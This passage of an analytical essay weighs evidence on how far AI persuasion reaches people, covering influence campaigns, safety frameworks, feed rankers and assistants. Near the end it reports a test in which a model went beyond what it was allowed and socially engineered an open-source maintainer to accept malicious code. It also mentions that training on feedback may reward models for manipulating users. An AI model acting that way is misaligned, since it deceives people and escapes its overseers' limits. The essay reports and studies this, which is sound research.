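Tappin adds that the effect of a persuasive chatbot depends on what people would have seen instead. When new persuasive content replaces other content, which researchers call displacement, the net effect is the difference between the two. In the tuition experiment, the chatbot added 20.3 points compared with seeing nothing political, but only 6.8 compared with seeing the video. If it replaced a video for the other side, it might add more than 20.3, because it would also remove an opposing message. Nobody has good data on which of these situations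 is most common.

### Influence campaigns with small and large audiences

Covert influence campaigns show how hard it is to reach people who aren't paid to listen. OpenAI rates the impact of the campaigns it finds on its products from 1 to 6. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media* (Johnson, 2026) reports that few score above 2 and most attract hardly any genuine attention. Their operators can use a language model to write as many comments as they like, but the accounts that post them have few followers.

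In October 2026, OpenAI described two exceptions in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*. It rated a Russian campaign in Latin America 5 and an Iranian campaign 4.

The Russian operators worked through the Social Research Center, a fake think tank supposedly led by an invented person named Mia Clark. According to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026), the centre claimed to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America. It employed local researchers, who produced most of its original material, apparently without knowing that they were working for Russians. The operators also made fakes, including an audio clip released during protests in Bolivia in May. In it, a supposed employee of the state water company warned that the government was about to cut off water to La Paz. The government issued an official denial.

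The Iranian operators invented at least seven journalists and offered real news sites articles about the war between the United States and Iran. About a dozen small and medium-sized outlets published or republished almost 100 of them. Many of the articles got few comments or reactions, so even a campaign with a rating of 4 could have a modest audience.

Both campaigns relied on audiences that other people had built. OpenAI found that placing stories in established media seemed to reach more people than running fake social media accounts, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). The Russian operators apparently used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to their superiors rather than to persuade the public. AI made some of the work easier, but the campaign reached people through local employees, journalists and a rumour alarming enough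 for people to pass on.

OpenAI's ratings measure how far a campaign spread, not whether it changed anyone's mind. An official denial shows that a rumour reached enough people to worry a government, but not how many believed it, and the denial may have spread the rumour further. The operators' own reports of success are poor evidence because operators have a reason to exaggerate to their superiors. OpenAI also knows only about the campaigns it has detected using its products. Nobody surveyed people in La Paz before and after the water rumour, so its effect per exposure is unknown.

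## What present exposure implies for forecasts of AI persuasion

On 25 October 2023, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, posted that he expected AI to surpass humans at persuasion long before it did so in general intelligence. The post appears in the University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI*. He was largely right about typed conversations on policy, where Hackenburg and colleagues found less than three years later that AI models beat champion debaters. Altman's prediction was about AI's ability to persuade, but most of the disagreement since then has been about how many people that ability would affect.

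### What people have forecast

In October 2025, Sam Altman said on Conversations with Tyler (*Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*) that if the whole world talks to one model that keeps learning from its users, the model might subtly convince people of something without anyone intending it. This danger doesn't depend on brilliant arguments. The host, economist Tyler Cowen, replied that as a professor he finds people "pretty hard to persuade". That is a fair point about any single conversation, but a bias in one widely used model pushes everyone the same way, whereas rival campaigns push people in different directions and partly cancel out.

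The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says the risk could either "increase sharply via training and dependence" or level off because the real world is complicated. It cites a study in which models trained with ten times as much computing power were about 1.8 percentage points more persuasive. At that rate, doubling a 12-point effect would take almost five million times as much computing power, so a sharp increase would have to come from something else, such as training models on whether they had convinced people.

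Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to the dangers it tests for. In the April 2026 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, a model reaches the threshold for this danger if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations and severe harm could reasonably be expected to follow. Only harm beyond what would happen without generative AI counts, which excludes the influence feeds already had before chatbots. The company calls the threshold exploratory. It recommends less security for these models than for those that could speed up AI research, because it expects the harm to develop more slowly and society to have some defences.

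*Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) reports nine Google DeepMind studies with over 10,000 participants in the UK, the US and India. The researchers told models to manipulate people's choices about investments and dietary supplements, among other things. The models did worst on health, and success in one area didn't predict success in another, so a single score for "persuasiveness" could be misleading.

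OpenAI moved in the opposite direction. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy, but OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dropped it. The company now tracks a risk only if it meets five criteria:

- there is a plausible route to harm
- tests can measure the capability
- the harm would be severe, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage
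- existing tools couldn't already cause it
- the harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy.

OpenAI wrote that persuasion didn't fit these criteria but didn't say which ones. The last two seem the hardest to meet, because propaganda is old, and opinions usually change slowly and can change back.

Dropping the category wasn't a prediction that AI won't persuade people. OpenAI kept its ban on using its products for political campaigning. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that the company might now be treating persuasion as a societal and regulatory issue. Harmful manipulation has since reappeared in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European legal requirements. Its definition of severe harm includes incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, a much lower threshold. OpenAI has not yet defined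 risk levels for manipulation, and it thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

Sceptics such as Nyhan and colleagues (2026), in *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, doubt that AI will change public opinion much. They expect that most people will keep following little political news and that lasting changes in opinion will remain difficult to produce at scale. They expect larger effects from groups with few resources, for whom AI makes monitoring and producing content easier, and from governments that control AI development, which could build their own narratives into it.

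*Misinformation reloaded?* (Simon, Altay and Mercier, 2023) argued that demand limits the spread of misinformation more than supply does. Most people see very little misinformation, so they wouldn't notice if its quality improved. *Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) reviewed the 2024 elections and concluded that the large effects many people had predicted didn't happen. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and elections* lists the difficulty of reaching the right audience among Simon and Altay's reasons. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that if every campaign and intelligence agency had access to superhuman persuasion, its effects should be visible by now, and finds no evidence of them. That is a reasonable argument against large effects, but a shift of a tenth of a percentage point wouldn't show up in opinion polls.

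In *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion* (2026), Linch, who writes for the research organisation Forethought, is far more worried. Linch thinks AI is reasonably likely to surpass the best human manipulators soon, and that many of the most probable routes to an AI takeover involve this ability. But in an earlier article, *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (2026), Linch agrees with the sceptics that today's models probably don't outdo professionals outside the laboratory.

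The two sides disagree mainly about whether getting people's attention is part of persuasion. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, calls persuasiveness the "easy" part and treats getting attention as a separate obstacle. Linch counts winning attention and building relationships as part of persuasion, so on this view a better persuader would also be better at finding an audience.

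| Forecast | Would look right if | Would look wrong if |
|---|---|---|
| Altman, 2023 | AI beats the best human persuaders outside paid text chats before it beats people at most other work | AI overtakes people at most work while the best human persuaders still win |
| Altman, 2025 | People randomly assigned one assistant drift towards its views over a year or more | They end up with the same views as people assigned a different assistant |
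| Bengio and colleagues | Training on user feedback or users' dependence makes AI much more persuasive, or the risk levels off because of real-world obstacles | Effects rise sharply for some unrelated reason |
| Google DeepMind | Manipulation causes severe extra harm, but slowly enough for people to respond | The harm comes too fast for any response |
| OpenAI | Harm from persuasion stays gradual and reversible | One campaign causes sudden or permanent harm on a huge scale |
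| Nyhan and colleagues, Simon and Altay | AI campaigns move public opinion by a point or less, or only briefly | An AI campaign moves it by several points for months |
| Linch | AI gets better than any human at winning attention and trust, as well as arguments | It stays at a professional's level while its other abilities keep improving |

### Feeds already select a lot and seem to change little

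One argument for expecting small effects is that software already ranks or recommends an estimated 26% to 44% of the average American adult's daily media, yet altering the Facebook and Instagram feeds of tens of thousands of people for three months had no visible effect on their opinions. On this argument, smarter software choosing from the same posts shouldn't have much effect either.

The problem with this argument is that today's feeds select posts for likes, comments, shares and viewing time, not for their effect on opinions. The null results show that opinions don't move much as a by-product of that selection, but they don't rule out larger shifts if a company selected posts to change opinions.

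The experiment with ebook shoppers shows how much a system's goal can matter. When a chatbot described sponsored books neutrally, 27% of people picked one, compared with 61% when the researchers told it to promote them. Anyone who tested only the neutral version would have concluded that chatbots hardly steer shoppers. Similarly, when Piccardi and colleagues re-ranked X to show fewer hostile posts, people's feelings about the other party improved by about two points in a week.

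Giving a system a new goal doesn't always have a detectable effect. Liu and colleagues deliberately slanted video recommendations and detected no polarising effect, and Luettgau and colleagues found no detectable effect when they told GPT-4o to argue for a side. But most of these trials were short, and the feed trials mainly involved people who had used ranked feeds for years. The X experiment suggested that a trial that only removes an algorithm can miss the algorithm's earlier influence.

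The argument still supports the narrower forecast that better click prediction in feeds probably won't change people's politics much. It provides very little evidence about software built to persuade.

### How a ranker could learn to change people's preferences

A ranker could also start changing people's preferences without anyone programming it to, if it learns to maximise engagement over weeks or months rather than to get the next click. Engineers can train a ranker for long-term engagement with reinforcement learning, in which software tries different actions and repeats those that earn the most reward over time.

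Suppose, using invented numbers, that a man watches 50% of the gardening videos in his feed and 40% of the angry political ones, and that each political video he is shown raises his chance of watching the next one by two percentage points, up to 80%. A ranker that maximizes the chance of the next view will always show gardening and get about 50 views from 100 videos. A ranker that maximizes total views will show politics from the start. It gets slightly fewer views at first, but after 20 videos the man watches 80% of the political ones, and the ranker ends up with about 76 views from 100 videos. It has learned to show this sequence because it produces more views, and nothing in the software represents the idea of changing his mind.

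In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues simulated users whose preferences depended on what they saw. Rankers trained to maximise engagement learned to steer those preferences. The researchers propose training a model on past records of how people's preferences change, then using it to predict how a new ranker would shift preferences before anyone releases it. Engineers can then penalise the ranker for moving preferences outside a range they consider safe. In the simulations, rankers trained this way avoided the manipulation and still produced engagement.

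The simulations show that this can happen, but not that it happens in real feeds. The effect depends on how much people's tastes respond to what a feed shows them. There seems to be no field evidence that a commercial feed has learned to shift preferences. In a study of YouTube, recommendations were more moderate than the videos partisan viewers chose, and they changed quickly when the viewing did. One wouldn't expect either from a system that had learned to radicalise people. But the study measured political slant, so it wouldn't have detected a shift in other interests, such as from gardening to football.

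Even without reinforcement learning, a company may favour rankers that happen to change users' habits. It could do this by testing 100 versions of a simpler ranker, each of which only predicts the next click, and keeping the ones that people use most after three months.

The evidence for chatbots is more direct. Bengio and colleagues report that training on human feedback may reward a model for manipulating users, and that products optimised for engagement, including some companion apps, can reinforce harmful beliefs. These findings support part of Altman's worry about accidental influence, but not necessarily his picture of one model convincing the world of one thing. A chatbot that learns to please people will tend to agree with each of them, which could leave a billion people more confident in many different opinions.

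### Platform owners already have an audience

An outside campaigner has to buy or earn attention, but a company that ranks a feed already has it. Facebook's ranking changes cut reactions to news posts by more than half. Language models add to this power because they can read every post and sort posts by the position they take. Piccardi and colleagues sorted posts this way without access to the platform's own ranking system, and most participants noticed no effect. A platform's owner could use the same method to favour one side, using only posts written by real people.

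Competition from other media limits a feed's power to persuade. The average American adult still spends more than two hours a day on broadcast and cable television, and most people use several apps, so someone with a slanted feed will hear the other side elsewhere. This protection would be much weaker in a country where the government controls most of the media.

Outsiders might also detect the slant. Suppose a platform increased posts favouring one candidate from 2.0% of its feed to 2.2%. By a common statistical rule of thumb, an auditor would need roughly 82,000 posts from before the change and as many from after it for a good chance of noticing. That is feasible because the largest TikTok election audit collected about 284,000 recommendations. Proving that the company did it on purpose is much harder, because the number of such posts also rises when the candidate has a good week, and the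 TikTok researchers couldn't separate the platform's rules from users' behaviour. Leaks by employees may be a bigger risk for the company.

The threat of users leaving probably restrains owners only if a change to the feed is obvious. Neither Facebook's test of showing more or less content from friends nor Piccardi's re-ranking had much effect on how long people used the apps. Many people complained of a suspected slant after TikTok's American transfer, but a server outage explained most of what outsiders could measure. Users' suspicions are therefore an unreliable sign of whether an owner is interfering.

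### Assistants don't have to recruit an audience

More than 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT every week, and they start the conversations themselves. OpenAI therefore wouldn't have the recruitment costs that made campaign chatbots so expensive, which are the main obstacle sceptics cite.

Some of the evidence has also changed since the sceptics first made their case. In 2023, Simon, Altay and Mercier set aside as "entirely speculative" the idea that chatbots might form relationships with people and then feed them misinformation. Bengio and colleagues now report that tens of millions of people use companion apps, and that people who interact with AI for longer and in more personal ways are more likely to find it persuasive. People do form relationships with chatbots, but there is still little evidence of anyone using these relationships for political persuasion.

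The main objection is that people rarely discuss politics with assistants. Only 3.9% of the conversations Zu examined touched on politics, and far fewer were about elections. A provider could bring politics into other conversations, but someone who asked for a recipe would presumably notice an argument about immigration in the answer.

Chatbots also add less influence when they replace other sources. Someone who asks a chatbot about a tax proposal might otherwise have used a search engine, and Luettgau and colleagues found that ordinary chatbots and search engines moved political views by about the same amount. If the chatbot's answer resembles what the person would have read anyway, it has no additional influence. This objection is strong when the assistant isn't trying to persuade, but weaker if the provider adds a slant that search results wouldn't have had.

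OpenAI prefers to monitor its products after release, which makes sense for catching outsiders who misuse them. Monitoring protects less against a bias in the assistant itself, because the company would be monitoring its own product.

Some kinds of persuasion don't need a large audience. The UK AI Security Institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) describes a test that summer in which a model went beyond what it was allowed to do to solve a cybersecurity challenge. Among other things, it used social engineering to try to get the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. Evidence about how much politics people see in a day is irrelevant to cases like this, which are closer to the ones that worry Linch most.

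### A simple model of three persuaders

A rough formula makes it easier to compare an outside campaigner with the owner of a feed and the provider of an assistant:

people persuaded = *N* × *k* × *e* × *p* × (1 − *d*)

*N* is the number of people reached, *k* is the number of conversations or exposures per person, and *e* is the share of people that each one causes to change sides. *p* is the fraction of that effect that lasts, and *d* is the fraction lost because the message displaced something that would have persuaded people in the same direction.

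The table covers three attempts to change opinions on one issue over three months. In one, a campaigner advertises its chatbot to 100 million people. The other two use a feed and an assistant, each with 100 million users.

| | Outside campaigner | Platform owner | Assistant provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| People reached (*N*) | 0.3–0.9 million | 100 million | 100 million |
| Conversations or exposures (*k*) | 1 | 1–50 | 0.1–2.5 |
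| Effect of each (*e*) | 2–20% | 0.01–0.1% | 0.5–5% |
| Fraction that lasts (*p*) | 15–40% | 15–40% | 15–40% |
| Fraction displaced (*d*) | 0–67% | 0–67% | 0–67% |
| **People persuaded** | **300–72,000** | **500–2 million** | **2,500–5 million** |

The campaigner's high figure for reach comes from the trial on Meta's apps, in which 0.88% of people who saw the advertisement had a conversation. The low figure allows for the possibility that people may trust a campaign less than a university. The high figure for effect is the 20 points that newer models achieved in surveys. The low figure assumes that only about a seventh of an older model's 13-point effect remains outside a survey.

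For the platform owner, *k* is the number of exposures that have a separate effect. If repetition adds nothing, *k* is 1 however many slanted posts a person sees. The effect per post is an assumption, chosen so that 50 posts could move at most 5% of people. That is similar to the effect X's feed had on some questions in seven weeks.

The assistant's *k* comes from OpenAI's message counts. An average of 26 messages a week is 338 in three months. Also assuming five messages per conversation, that makes 68 conversations, of which about 2.5 would be political and 0.1 would be about elections. The effect per conversation is a guess, set lower than the campaigner's because a provider that wanted to keep its customers would have to be subtle.

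The range for persistence runs from the effect AI still had after ten months to the effect it still had after five weeks. The highest displacement figure comes from the tuition experiment, where the chatbot's advantage was two-thirds smaller when the alternative was a persuasive video. Displacement could also help the persuader if the message replaced one for the other side.

A different assumption matters most for each of the three:

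- For the campaigner, it is how well the chatbot works on people who aren't taking part in a survey. With a 2% effect, the most it could persuade is 7,200 people.
- For the platform owner, it is whether repeated exposures add up. If they don't, the maximum falls from 2 million to 40,000.
- For the assistant provider, it is which conversations it can use. If only those about elections count, the maximum falls from 5 million to 200,000.

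All three ranges start close to zero, so the evidence does not rule out the sceptics' forecast, even for a company with a huge audience. But the upper ends are very different, because the difficulty of getting attention firmly limits the campaigner and not the platform or the AI company. The campaigner would probably do better with ordinary advertisements. Much of the sceptics' evidence comes from elections and influence campaigns in which outsiders were trying to reach people, so it is weaker evidence about what a platform or an AI company could do.

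The formula also assumes that each of them is trying to persuade people, and it doesn't estimate how likely that is. A company that tried would risk losing its customers' trust and possibly facing legal trouble, for an uncertain gain.

### What European rules could change

The EU's 2022 Digital Services Act could change how people's feeds work and how much researchers can find out about those feeds. It requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer a version of each recommender that doesn't use profiling, meaning automated analysis of personal data to predict things such as a user's interests or behaviour.

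Moving to chronological feeds may only slightly reduce how much of what people see is selected by software. In the 2023 experiment on X, about a quarter of participants were already using the chronological feed, although it wasn't the default. If a quarter of the time people spend on Facebook, Instagram, X and similar apps moved to chronological feeds, the ranked share of the average day would fall by about two percentage points, based on the American figures. On TikTok, the share might not fall at all, because software would still have to pick from millions of videos, perhaps by popularity.

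A feed without profiling would make it harder for a ranker to learn how to shift one person's tastes. But unless the feed was strictly chronological, the platform's owner could still move one side's posts up for everybody. The X experiment suggests that people who switch to a feed without profiling would keep seeing accounts they had discovered through the algorithm, so the option may matter more for new users.

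The law's rules on data access could do more to improve the estimates. Since October 2025, approved researchers have been able to request unpublished data from large platforms to study systemic risks in the EU, including risks to elections. They could ask what share of the viewing from YouTube's recommendations goes to channels the viewer doesn't subscribe to, which is the largest uncertainty in the estimate for strangers' content. They might also be able to get results from a platform's own experiments, which would help estimate causal shares.

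Bengio and colleagues call for more research on the role of content-distributing systems, such as social media platforms, in AI influence, and records like these would be a good place to start. But platform records cover only what people saw and clicked on, so researchers would need to combine them with surveys of what people believed afterwards. The law was written for platforms and search engines, and how far it covers chatbots depends on how regulators classify them.
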